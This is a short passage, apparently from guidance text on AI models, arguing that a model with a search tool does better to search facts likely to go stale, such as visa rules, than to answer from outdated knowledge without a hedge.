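
A needless search takes seconds, while a user who trusts an outdated answer given without a hedge may book a trip under old visa rules. When the model has a search tool and the fact is likely to go out of date within months, it should search without first working out a precise probability that the fact has changed. That precision matters mainly when the model has no tool, like the example model, or is about to do something that is hard to reverse.
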